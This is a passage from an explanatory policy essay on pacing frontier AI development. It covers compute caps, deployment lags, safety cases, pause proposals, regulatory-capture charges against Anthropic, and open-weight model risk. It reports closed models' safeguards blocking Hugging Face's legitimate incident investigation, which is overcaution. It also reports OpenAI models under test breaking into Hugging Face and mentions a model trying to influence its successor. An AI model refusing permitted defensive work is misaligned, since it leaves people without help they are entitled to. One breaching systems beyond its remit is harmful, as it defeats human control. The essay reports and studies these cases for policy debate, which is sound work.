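Larsen and Dean would directly limit the computation a company uses for capabilities research. The company would first log everything that runs on its chips, sort the work into research that improves capabilities and everything else, and publish the shares, which an independent auditor would verify. In their made-up example, capabilities research takes 64 percent of the company's computation, serving customers 19 percent, and safety and other research 4 percent. A 15 percent cap would force that company to cut the computation it uses for capabilities research by more than three-quarters. It could use the freed chips for safety research or for serving customers, which brings in revenue.

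The estimated delay is so much longer because a cap slows experiments and training from the first day, even if AI is still contributing little to the research. Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any single detail, and they expect even a year's delay to be too short to prevent an AI takeover. They want governments to use the year to prepare something more durable.

The hardest part is deciding which work counts as capabilities research. Many experiments make a model both safer and more capable, so Larsen and Dean would count anything that improves capabilities. The AI Futures Project had proposed an alternative in August that would require companies to use at least 70 percent of their computation for outside customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish the results of their safety research and most of the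 code, to stop them from disguising capabilities work as safety research. A company that cheated would pay for the computation and give the benefits to its competitors. However, companies might keep their most advanced methods out of the safety research to avoid revealing them, which would make the research less useful.

A waiting period has a similar problem, because someone must decide whether a model was helping with AI research or with ordinary office work. Both rules would therefore depend on embedded evaluators, though evaluators would not slow development by themselves.

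The two measures also slow development at different times. According to the AI Futures Project, limits on computation slow it mostly while models are still relatively weak, whereas waiting periods, which allow only older models in research, have more effect later. The group considers later slowing more valuable because the danger is greater then and more capable models can help with safety research. But later slowing may come too late, and early slowing gives companies time to secure their models against theft. Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judged limits on computation about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and thought a combination would be best if politics allowed it. They considered the difference small enough that supporters should push for whichever is more feasible.

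California's SB 27 would combine a waiting period with a cap on the percentage of computation that the largest developers can use for frontier research, Lifland and colleagues report. Both limits would start on April 1, 2027, and cover companies that spent more than $1 billion on such research in the previous year and have trained a model above 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Futures Project is enthusiastic about the bill but not independent of it, because it advised one of the bill's sponsoring organizations.

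### Waiting for a convincing safety case

According to Lifland, Amodei is more drawn to a different way of pacing the industry. The government would block the training or use of models that reach certain levels of capability unless safety and security had improved to match. In the strictest form, a company would have to present a safety case, an argument that a model will not cause serious harm or escape human control. If outside auditors were not convinced, development would stop until the company had addressed their concerns.

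A limit on risk, enforced by outside assessors, is very attractive because it slows companies only when there is a reason to. In August the AI Futures Project called this its best guess at the ideal system. Under a risk limit, a company might be allowed to move faster if it chose a safer but less efficient design, a choice that would gain it nothing under a compute cap. Regulators could also respond to a specific problem, for example by making a company withdraw a model caught trying to influence its successor.

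In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the same group, Westover (2026) argues that nobody can operate such a system yet. Researchers don't know, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable of causing great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgment while companies pressed them to let development continue, and they might approve dangerous models. Westover also thinks the method would slow development too late. A company could build up dangerous knowledge, which thieves might steal, long before it had a model that failed the test.

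Judging by the group's own numbers, the science is far from ordinary safety engineering. In the August post's example, assessors would allow each company about a 1 percent chance per month of causing an irreversible AI takeover. With three companies, the total risk would be roughly 40 percent over a year and a half. US aviation rules allow no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. The 1 percent figure was only an illustration, but the group chose it because it doubted that the United States could get the risk much lower on its own without falling behind China.

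The Fable dispute supports Westover's concern about judgment, since officials and Anthropic could not agree on how dangerous one jailbreak was. It also illustrates the August post's warning that a government could use risk assessments to punish a company it dislikes. A compute cap is much harder to abuse this way because the same percentage applies to every company. Westover would therefore start with a crude limit, such as allowing only models at least six months old to be used in AI research, while researchers develop better ways to assess risk.

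That is a good argument against relying on safety cases alone, but it doesn't show that the government should lack the power to block a model. Lifland agrees that disputed judgments are unavoidable and still supports such a power, because the alternative is to trust companies to weigh public risks against their own benefits.

### The case for pausing now

Lifland would prefer to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the negotiations failed, he would let development resume as slowly as competition with China allowed. He does not believe that researchers are within a year or two of knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. If he is right, neither a 90-day wait nor a one-year delay would be long enough. Amodei claims that good choices can make the risks "very small," but if Lifland is right, that would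 take much more time than Amodei asks for.

Under the pause Lifland's group described in August, companies could keep selling existing products but would have to use all their computation to serve customers, leaving none for training. They could still prepare by generating training data in advance, and their staff could keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. At the time, some members of the group thought aggressive limits would clearly be good immediately, while others expected little or no benefit before AI could fully automate software engineering.

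Katja Grace (2026) argues in *Live disagreements with people around me* that too little regulation would be a vastly worse mistake than too much, because too much would delay AI's benefits while too little could end in catastrophe. She also thinks a stop is unlikely to last for an extremely long time, because people would not forget about such a useful technology. Her argument depends on how large the danger is, so someone who thinks careful developers can keep the risk small has much less reason to accept the delay.

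Amodei rejects a pause because he thinks that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. A verified international agreement would greatly weaken the objection about authoritarian states, which is why Lifland wants to use a pause to seek one. The main disagreement is over whether companies can build powerful AI safely, and Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts that they can more than he argues for it.

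Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was giving his personal view, argued in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* that the hard questions are how restraint would work in practice and whether it would then be desirable. He was fairly pessimistic about the prospects for both domestic and international rules, though less so for domestic ones. But he warned against assuming that today's political limits are permanent, because governments have made enormous efforts before when they had the will, and because they could control the concentrated supply of chips that frontier AI depends on.

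## Do strict rules protect the companies that ask for them?

David Sacks repeated a popular suspicion when he called the companies' appeals for a slowdown a bid for regulatory capture. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) reviews the cynical explanations for the companies' warnings. Some people think the warnings are advertising, meant to suggest that an AI that could kill everyone must also be good at office work. Others think they distract from present harms such as plagiarism. Alexander writes that the most popular explanation is capture, in which only a few large, well-connected companies end up with permission to build AI.

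### How a safety rule can keep out competitors

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, combines George Stigler's economic model of how industries influence their regulators with Bruce Yandle's idea of "Bootleggers and Baptists". Laws against selling alcohol on Sundays pleased churches and also bootleggers, who had no legal competition that day. An industry can likewise gain from a rule that sincere campaigners want for other reasons. R Street adds that people in the industry may share the campaigners' concerns, but that the rule still tends to hurt small firms most.

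One reason strict rules might protect large companies is that some compliance costs are the same for every developer. Suppose a rule makes each developer spend $10 million a year on tests, reports and auditors. That is 0.1 percent of revenue for a company that brings in $10 billion, but 10 percent for one that brings in $100 million. These figures are invented, but any cost that doesn't grow with a company's size takes a larger share of a smaller company's revenue.

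The leading company may also help define the test. R Street Institute's *The political economy of artificial intelligence* says that lawmakers who lack expertise turn to the firms they want to regulate, so AI incumbents often write their own rules. A company can then recommend the tests it already runs, which its competitors would have to build from scratch. If the rule also delays rivals or bans free models, customers have fewer alternatives and the leader can charge more. The Alpena News' *Against AI regulatory capture* (2026) gives the extreme precedent of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated American airlines and approved no new major long-distance carrier in 40 years.

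The conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity applied this argument to AI in 2023, the week Sam Altman testified to the Senate. *Congress should not create Sam Altman's regulatory moat for AI* said that licensing was easy for Altman to support because OpenAI was already established and had billions of dollars behind it. Even a startup with a better product, the group argued, would avoid growing large enough to fall under the rules. The group also warned that officials could use licenses to make companies do what the government wanted. Incumbents face that danger too, as Anthropic did when the Commerce Department forced it to withdraw Fable and Mythos.

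Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI to banks, telecommunications companies and defense ministries, made the charge the day after Amodei's September essay. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accepts in *Who Gets to Define the Rules for AI?* that AI needs guardrails but objects to a "cartel" of Silicon Valley companies writing them. He compares their plans to the American system for rating bonds. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission gave official status to three rating agencies and never published criteria for how another firm could qualify. The companies that issued the bonds paid for the ratings. Twenty-five years later there were still only three agencies, and they went on to give top ratings to the mortgage securities behind the financial crisis. Gomez also cites a 1985 European antitrust waiver, which carmakers won by arguing that cars were too complex and dangerous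 for just anyone to sell and service.

The ratings example is a warning about outside auditors, because developers would also pay their auditors under the FRONTIER Act. Randomly assigning evaluators, as Anthropic's June framework proposes, would address part of the problem. Who could become an evaluator would still matter, and published criteria for evaluators would prevent the closed list that Gomez describes.

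"Cartel" best fits Amodei's idea that companies should agree among themselves on limits to progress. Competition law exists partly to stop rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so the companies might need an exemption. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption a ruse. The cartel objection is much weaker against the law Amodei proposed in November, because a limit set by Congress would not require companies to agree on anything. That difference would not reassure Carney (2026), who argues in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants* that the industry has no need to capture rules it created.

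The critics have interests too. Cohere competes with the companies it accuses, and Sacks is an investor. Research on industry influence also suggests that it can lead to less regulation as well as more. Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) studied how the AI industry captures policy and found that the most frequent justifications were that regulation stifles innovation, that rules are red tape, and that the national interest is at stake. Opponents of strict controls use all three. By this account, if AI companies persuade a government to leave them alone because China will otherwise win, that government may be just as captured as one that licenses them.

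### Why a slowdown is an odd thing for a captor to want

The economist Alex Tabarrok argued in September that the usual model of regulatory capture does not fit the companies' calls for a pause, and his colleague Tyler Cowen agreed in *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026). The airline regulator, for example, kept newcomers out while the existing airlines went on flying, whereas a limit on frontier development would mainly restrict the companies asking for it.

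A defender of the capture theory can answer that a general slowdown would also preserve the companies' current ranking. The leader could keep selling its best model without having to pay to build the next one before a rival did. But if that were the plan, the companies would be cutting their investment, and Cowen points out that their race to buy computing power is intensifying. He calls this "the real variable to watch" because it costs real money. The spending is good evidence against a plan to stop competing, but weaker evidence that the companies are insincere about safety. A company might want a limit on everybody and still prepare for a world without one, and it can also use the same chips to serve customers.

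Cowen's own explanation is that Amodei, Altman and Musk each believe the world would be best served if their own company won. He thinks they are sincerely worried about safety but even more worried about losing to someone they don't trust. This would explain why they keep competing while warning about a race.

Alexander argues that they are sincere, citing evidence from before they had anything to sell. Amodei discussed the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in a recorded debate in October 2013, when he did not work in the technology industry and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. As an OpenAI employee in 2017, he said on a podcast that he hoped organizations working on AI could be made to cooperate on safety. He also hired a policy adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of laboratories to avoid an arms race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's Greg Brockman kept returning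 to how the company could raise more money and win.

People with no such stake give similar warnings, Alexander adds. Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and several researchers gave up valuable shares to leave companies they considered reckless. This makes it very unlikely that the companies invented the danger to win favorable laws. But as R Street's account of Baptists implies, a person can believe in a danger and still write rules that favor their employer. Alexander's history is therefore better evidence of what Amodei believes than of whether Anthropic's bills favor the company.

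### Telling capture from concern

A company that mainly wanted protection would avoid the rules that restrict it most, try to get small competitors covered by the rules, and change nothing until the law required it. Anthropic is the most useful company to check because it now asks for the strictest rules.

The waiting period that Amodei proposed in November would set back the leading company the most, because it would give up the best research tool. He also accepted that the government could block a model during training based on its own judgment of the risk. These are strange requests from a company seeking protection, especially one whose products the same government had recently forced off the market.

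Anthropic has been less willing to accept strict rules in actual legislation. In 2024 it asked California to weaken enforcement that would apply before harm occurred. Its June framework let lawmakers forbid an agency to act on its own view of the risk, and its leaked draft of federal legislation included the preemption clause that Amodei later admitted was too broad. Congress may soon test his newer promises, since the November midterms favored candidates who back AI regulation, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*. How hard Anthropic lobbies for a bill that would slow its own research will be better evidence of its commitment to strict rules than any essay.

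The timing of the companies' positions gives the capture theory some support. OpenAI favored licensing in 2023, when it was the clear leader, and no longer wants the government to approve models. Anthropic objected to prescriptive rules in 2024, when it was a challenger, and asks for them now that, in Karpf's judgment, it is winning. With only two companies, this could be a coincidence. Amodei says Anthropic changed its position because the models became much more dangerous in between, and Mythos is evidence that they did. But the growing danger can't explain why OpenAI moved in the other direction.

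Small developers do well under most of the proposals. Anthropic's plan would exempt most of them, because its revenue threshold is $500 million a year. In the invented example above, the $10 million cost would be at most 2 percent of revenue for a company that crossed the threshold, instead of 10 percent. Americans for Prosperity's worry that startups would stay small to avoid the rules is also much weaker under this plan, because few companies with $500 million in revenue would turn away customers to save $10 million. When the White House's AI czar accused Anthropic of making "woke AI", Amodei promised in his reply that the company supports AI startups, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

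Exempting startups does not protect a frontier company's most important competitors, the other large developers and the makers of free models. A power to withdraw a model after release would be much harder on a company that publishes its weights than on Anthropic. *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI* (Nichols, 2026) reports that Anthropic was the only one of the biggest AI companies that did not sign Jensen Huang's July letter supporting open-weight models. Its absence fits the capture theory, but a company that thought publishing powerful weights was dangerous would not have signed either.

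Anthropic has several times acted without being forced to. It kept Mythos from the public in April, promised to admit embedded evaluators regardless of what its competitors did, and postponed a training run by about six weeks in November. But it also loosened its safety policy in February. Futurism quotes the company's reasoning that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the company's stock market listing, which went ahead in November.

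Anthropic's February argument assumes that pausing alone means dropping out of the race. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a milder pause, in which a company would stop its capabilities research, move the staff to alignment and products, and resume if nobody followed. The company could define the pause in terms of its own teams, which is much simpler than agreeing on a definition with competitors. Irving admits that a promise to resume would depend on ambiguous evidence about what rivals were doing, and that companies rarely act on such evidence. Even so, a temporary pause would risk far less than a permanent withdrawal. Anthropic's 14-day wait before using new models in research is a small step of this kind.

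The record as a whole fits Cowen's description better than it fits either a plot or pure public spirit. Anthropic has given up some money and time, but has not done anything that would make it lose the lead.

### Should sincere companies police themselves?

Karpf's objection would apply even if Anthropic passed every test. He believes that Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes. But in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest "are not, and cannot be, aligned", so the public should not depend on his conscience to restrain his self-interest.

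Karpf concentrates on the embedded evaluators, who would be invited by the company and so lack the legal backing and threat of heavy fines that support the bank supervisors Amodei compared them to. He also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator with the same skills, working in the same office for a fifth of the salary, would sooner or later apply for one of those. If the evaluators earned as much as the staff, the money would probably come from people who had also invested in Anthropic. He thinks a more likely precedent than bank supervisors is Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

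Amodei named METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, as a suitable evaluator. Karpf quotes the writer SE Gyges, who says that METR is too small and not meaningfully independent, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has over it.

Karpf goes too far when he says that Amodei wants to trust the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had already called for a government power to block models, and his November proposal would also make embedded evaluators compulsory. The problem of pay would remain, though public funding and a ban on evaluators joining the company for a year or two afterwards would help. Such a ban would make it harder to recruit good people. In the meantime, Karpf prefers the approach of Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, who says the commission could use its existing powers much more aggressively.

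Moving the work into government would reduce the conflict of interest, but the government would still depend on the companies. The legal scholar Elettra Bietti and the researcher Anne Bellon argue in an article that technology companies can shape law because they control the information and infrastructure that public institutions need (summarized in Legal Theory Blog's *Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture*, 2026). Officials who test a frontier model need the developer to give them access to it and explain how it was built, which is a good reason to require that access by law.

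Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has a more basic complaint about letting Anthropic decide what safety means. She says that since its first safety policy, the company has focused too much on future catastrophes and too little on the harm its products can already do. Criminals have used Claude for fraud and to try to write malware, and someone recently used it to steal data from the Mexican government. She thinks Anthropic is now dropping a "veneer of safety" that it had used for marketing. The data theft suggests that present harms and future catastrophes overlap more than her criticism allows, because the same skills that make a model useful to a thief could make it a threat to a whole country.

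### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, shortly before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety released *The MisAnthropic Statement*, signed by many prominent people. It accuses the company of warning about recursive self-improvement while racing to achieve it first. It says that Anthropic uses its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff, that it has "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation", and that it is "not a safe AI company". The organizers say they single out Anthropic because it is the only company in the race that presents itself as a safety company.

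The range of signatories is unusual. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, notes that they include Nobel and Turing prize winners as well as Guillaume Verdon, better known as Beff Jezos, a leading advocate of faster AI development. Nate Soares, whose research institute wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence, also signed, as did Irving; Lawrence Lessig, who had campaigned for SB 1047; and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI. People who agree on so little else are unlikely to share a hidden motive, but their disagreement also means that legislators cannot infer from the signatures what to do. The statement proposes no laws, and Verdon and Soares would presumably want opposite ones.

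Some of its specific charges are stronger than others. Anthropic did weaken its pledges, but it is unfair to say it did so "quietly", because it published the new policy along with its reasons. The leaked preemption clause is decent evidence of self-serving lobbying, but the proposal for a waiting period is evidence against it. The charge of racing is the hardest to dispute. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that people at the company know how serious the dangers are but are "locked in a race" (Fortune, 2026). By his account, they believe that no rival would be as responsible, which is very close to what Cowen describes.

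Anthropic had answered Coxon by saying that it has "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and has always been open about the risks, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts 'strongest safeguards' as AI warning dogs IPO push*. It pointed to its tests for dangerous capabilities and its policy on when it should slow down. That is a reasonable defense against the claim that it is less safe than its competitors, but Coxon and the signatories were asking whether any company should be in the AI race. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that the newly public company was losing allies who had helped make it.

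Amodei defended Anthropic's strategy in his essay of November 30, twelve days after the statement. He wrote that the company had many times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that responsible practices are possible and its competitors copy them to win over recruits and customers. Mowshowitz agrees that this happens but replies that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race toward superintelligence. He argues that a company could set the same good example from second place, which Amodei concedes.

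## Should developers be allowed to release the weights of powerful models?

In July 2026, more than two hundred technology companies and organizations signed a letter defending open-weight models. Anthropic did not sign, and some critics took this as further evidence of self-interest. Whatever Anthropic's motives, releasing weights makes a model harder to withdraw. Officials could take Fable off the market within hours because it ran on Anthropic's servers. If Anthropic had published the weights, an order to the company would not have affected copies on other people's machines.

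### What developers give up and what users gain

The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* points out that once developers publish a model's weights, they permanently lose the ability to monitor its use or withdraw it. Anyone who has the weights can also remove the safeguards the developer trained into the model.

A license can forbid harmful uses, but it is hard to enforce against users the developer can't monitor. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's license prohibited. It also warns that people who retrain a model for an innocent purpose can weaken its safety training without noticing.

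Open weights benefit users for much the same reason they worry regulators: the developer has no control over them. A bank or hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending confidential records to anyone, and can keep the same version for as long as it likes. Customers who had built products on Fable lost access to it for 19 days in June, whereas the developer of an open model cannot change or retire the copy a customer already has. Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* adds that companies can run such a model without an internet connection.

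Releasing weights also helps researchers, since some safety research, including some of AISI's own, requires direct access to them. However, Özcan and colleagues note that outsiders can't reproduce a model released this way without its training data and code.

Open models are also cheaper to use, including for attackers. AISI ran models through long simulated cyberattacks and estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a run of 100 million tokens would cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* explains that any company with servers can offer an open model, so competition pushes the price toward the cost of the computing.

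### The July letter

The letter was a response to reports that US officials might restrict Chinese open-weight models. Officials suspected Chinese companies of large-scale distillation from American models. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the letter as first issued on July 24, had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets. Others kept joining, so reported totals conflict. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a copy of the letter with the same date, lists about 270 companies and organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

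The signatories argue that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and that competition keeps prices down and spreads the gains. They say customers would not be locked in to one supplier. On safety, they argue that outsiders can find flaws in an open model and develop safeguards for it, while a few closed models would be "single points of failure" that could break or be misused without outsiders noticing. They also argue that defenders need models about as capable as the ones attackers use.

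They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". A developer cannot control the weights after release, and it is difficult to trace modified versions or reverse their spread. They propose avoiding "premature restrictions" and tying protections to harms that have actually occurred. They also ask the government to give startups and researchers more access to computing. They want to keep distillation legal as a general technique and deal with unlawful copying through narrower rules.

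The comparison with open-source software is the weakest part of the argument that releasing weights improves safety. When volunteers find a flaw in an open-source program, they publish a fix that protects users who install it. A safer version of an AI model doesn't help in the same way, because a criminal can keep using the old one. The argument that open models help defenders is stronger, since defenders can use them to find and fix flaws in their own software.

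The long list of signatories is also less impressive than it looks. Two days before the letter, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI and Google then signed after their absence became a news story, according to Masnick's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026). Warning about these models is compatible with signing the letter, because the letter doesn't oppose testing and didn't oblige OpenAI or Google to publish the weights of their best models.

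### Anthropic's answer

On July 27, Amodei replied for Anthropic that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would protect Anthropic from competition but do little for security, because legitimate American businesses are not the ones likely to misuse a model.

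His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. This danger doesn't depend on whether the government publishes the weights, and the worst model might be one it keeps secret. His second fear is that people will misuse powerful models for cyber or biological attacks, or that the models will be badly aligned. He thinks open weights may increase this second risk, wherever the model comes from.

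Anthropic asks for three things:

1. **Chip controls.** The United States should not sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment to China, and should stop smuggling and other workarounds.
2. **Action against industrial-scale distillation.** Copying lets Chinese developers come within months of American models with far fewer chips than they would otherwise need.
3. **Mandatory safety testing.** All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo tests for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release. Less capable models, such as those from startups and universities, would be exempt.

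Amodei agrees with the signatories that open weights widen access, strengthen some competition and give customers more control. He rejects their claims that openness necessarily makes safeguards easier to develop and helps defenders more than attackers. His main example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, whereas a defense would take years even in the best case. He wants tests to settle such questions, and says they would work only if they were global, so China would have to take part.

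Anthropic does not explain in this reply what should happen to an open model that fails the tests. The omission matters more for open models than for closed ones, because the developer of a closed model could add monitoring or limit access and then release it. Open models have few comparable safeguards, so failing would often mean that the weights stay private. Scott Alexander's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, on Astral Codex Ten, calls the company's statement ambiguous for a similar reason. Alexander says the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year. If he is right, a rule that allows only models without dangerous capabilities could soon exclude the best open models without anyone passing a ban.

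Masnick puts this objection more harshly in his full headline, accusing Anthropic of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good. He also notes that the company has never released an open-weight model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya (2026) considers Anthropic's cyber concerns credible but warns that restrictions may favor large companies and will not stop sophisticated attackers. Just Security reads the reply as an attempt to target Chinese models while sparing open models in general. That fairly describes the measures on chips and distillation, but the testing rule would apply equally to an American model.

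The government has since acted on part of the first request. On November 16, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced American chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in other countries. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that overseas data centers serving companies in China and several other countries must now identify their end users. Chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries also face additional licensing requirements. Companies have done more than the government against distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that Anthropic now stops users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning.

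### How much risk does an open model add?

Marginal risk is the harm that an open model adds beyond what people can already do with closed models and other tools. Suppose criminals carry out 100 serious cyberattacks a year, and would carry out 110 after a company publishes a new model. The marginal risk is 10 attacks, even if the criminals used the new model in all 110. If defenders used the same model to prevent 15 of those attacks, the total would fall to 95, and the release would have made people safer. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones, so both sides rely on indirect evidence.

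The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* argues that open models add little to the danger of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, because an attacker needs practical expertise, a laboratory, materials and equipment, none of which a text-producing model supplies. It adds that closed models can give much of the same written help, and that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does.

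The point about laboratories and materials is strong, at least while people still have to do the physical work. The comparison with closed models is weaker because it ignores differences in safeguards. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes a 2026 evaluation by the safety organization SaferAI, in which GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the leading closed models on cyber and biology tasks and refused none of the risky tasks testers gave it. Two models with the same knowledge can carry different risks if only one company refuses dangerous requests and watches for suspicious users.

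The argument about foreign models has a different weakness, since every developer can make it in turn. One more open model adds little risk if a comparable one is already available, but ten releases, each slightly more capable than the one before, could together add a great deal.

Evidence of harm is limited. In July 2025, Özcan and colleagues wrote that nobody had seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against treating this as proof of safety because the models were improving quickly. By June 2026, security researchers were reporting interest from criminals. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how to use GLM-5.2. The technology company Graphistry was recommending the same model for cybersecurity work. It was the first open model that Graphistry had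 tested and found good enough.

The best demonstration of what such a model can do came in October. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarizes an experiment with the browser Firefox, whose developers sometimes publish the code for a security fix before users receive the update. Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks would have needed only one click from a victim. This is good evidence of a dangerous ability at a price many criminals could afford, but it doesn't show how many criminals would use it, or how many of them lacked another way to do the same thing.

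### Did closed models fail the defenders at Hugging Face?

Supporters of open weights often cite an attack that took place in July, less than two weeks before the letter. OpenAI models that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, which later helped persuade Amodei to call for pacing. Hugging Face said that its security team first tried to investigate with a leading American model, but that the model's safeguards blocked the work. Hugging Face then turned to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, according to Fortune (2026).

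Several accounts agree that the investigators had to submit large numbers of real attack commands and that the safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The Stack reports that the team then ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines to analyze more than 17,000 log entries. Hugging Face did not name the models that had refused, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

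According to the later account, Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, and the open model GLM-5.2 helped the team work out what had happened. Fortune wrongly wrote that the company used the model to detect the attack. Hugging Face also has a stake in how people interpret the attack, because its business depends on open models and it was one of the first companies to sign the letter.

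The case is still good evidence that safeguards on closed models can obstruct legitimate security work. Closed developers could partly solve this by giving verified defenders a less restricted version, but Anthropic's program for doing so did not cover Fable at the time, according to the security company PromptArmor. Fable users also had to let Anthropic log their requests and have people review them, which many organizations could not accept when submitting logs full of passwords and customer data. An open model avoids that problem because organizations can run it on their own computers and keep the data there.

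But Hugging Face could read the logs with GLM-5.2, which had been public since June and was several months behind the frontier. The case therefore supports keeping capable open models available to defenders. It gives much less support to the claim that developers should immediately publish the weights of every new frontier model.

### How much time does the lag give defenders?

Open-weight models have usually trailed the best closed ones, which gives the world some warning of what open models will soon be able to do. AISI describes this lag as a window in which defenders can use the strongest closed models to prepare. Several groups have estimated how long the lag is. Lyptus Research, as reported by The Decoder, measured how long a person would need for the hacking tasks that each model can complete. Epoch AI tracks general capability as well as cybersecurity.

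| Estimate by | Models compared | Ability measured | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Up to October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| AISI | January to September 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Up to early 2026 | Cyber | 5.7 months |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI | Up to June 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Up to October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

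AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as closed models from four months earlier. On a long simulated attack against a company network, it got only as far as a model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it comes from fewer tests. AISI also thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

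Epoch AI's lag can be applied to Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic withheld in April 2026 because of its hacking skill:

April 2026 + 6 to 7 months = October to November 2026

By that estimate, an open model should have caught up by now. The best candidate in Epoch AI's October comparison was GLM-5.3, which Z.ai announced in August. Counting the lag back from August puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed models of January or February, so it was still behind Mythos Preview overall.

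Results on individual tests are more mixed. Tabbit, repeating a VentureBeat report, compares GLM-5.3 with Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent and Mythos 5 scored 83.8 percent. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into attacks, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent and Mythos 5 scored 78 percent. By August, about four months after Mythos Preview, an open model had therefore caught up at finding flaws but was still well behind at exploiting them. AISI had warned in July that the usual lag might not predict how soon open models would match Mythos Preview's unusually large jump.

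Defenders can fix many vulnerabilities in those months. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said that a first evaluation with Mythos Preview led to fixes for 271 vulnerabilities in a single release (Willison, 2026). He concluded that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively". Mozilla, which makes Firefox, fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with about 420 in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* attributes the increase partly to better models and partly to the team's improved methods for using them.

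Mozilla is close to a best case because it had early access and expert staff, and can send users updates over the internet. But the software in a hospital scanner or a water plant may go years without an update. Epoch AI's experiment also showed that attackers can use a published fix as a guide, so organizations have to install fixes much faster than they used to.

In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open models were catching up so fast that debating limits on Mythos no longer made sense. The Firefox results suggest that limits were still worth debating. Limiting access could not keep these abilities from attackers forever, but it gave at least some defenders several months to fix flaws before a comparable open model existed.

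### Should governments wait for the first serious harm?

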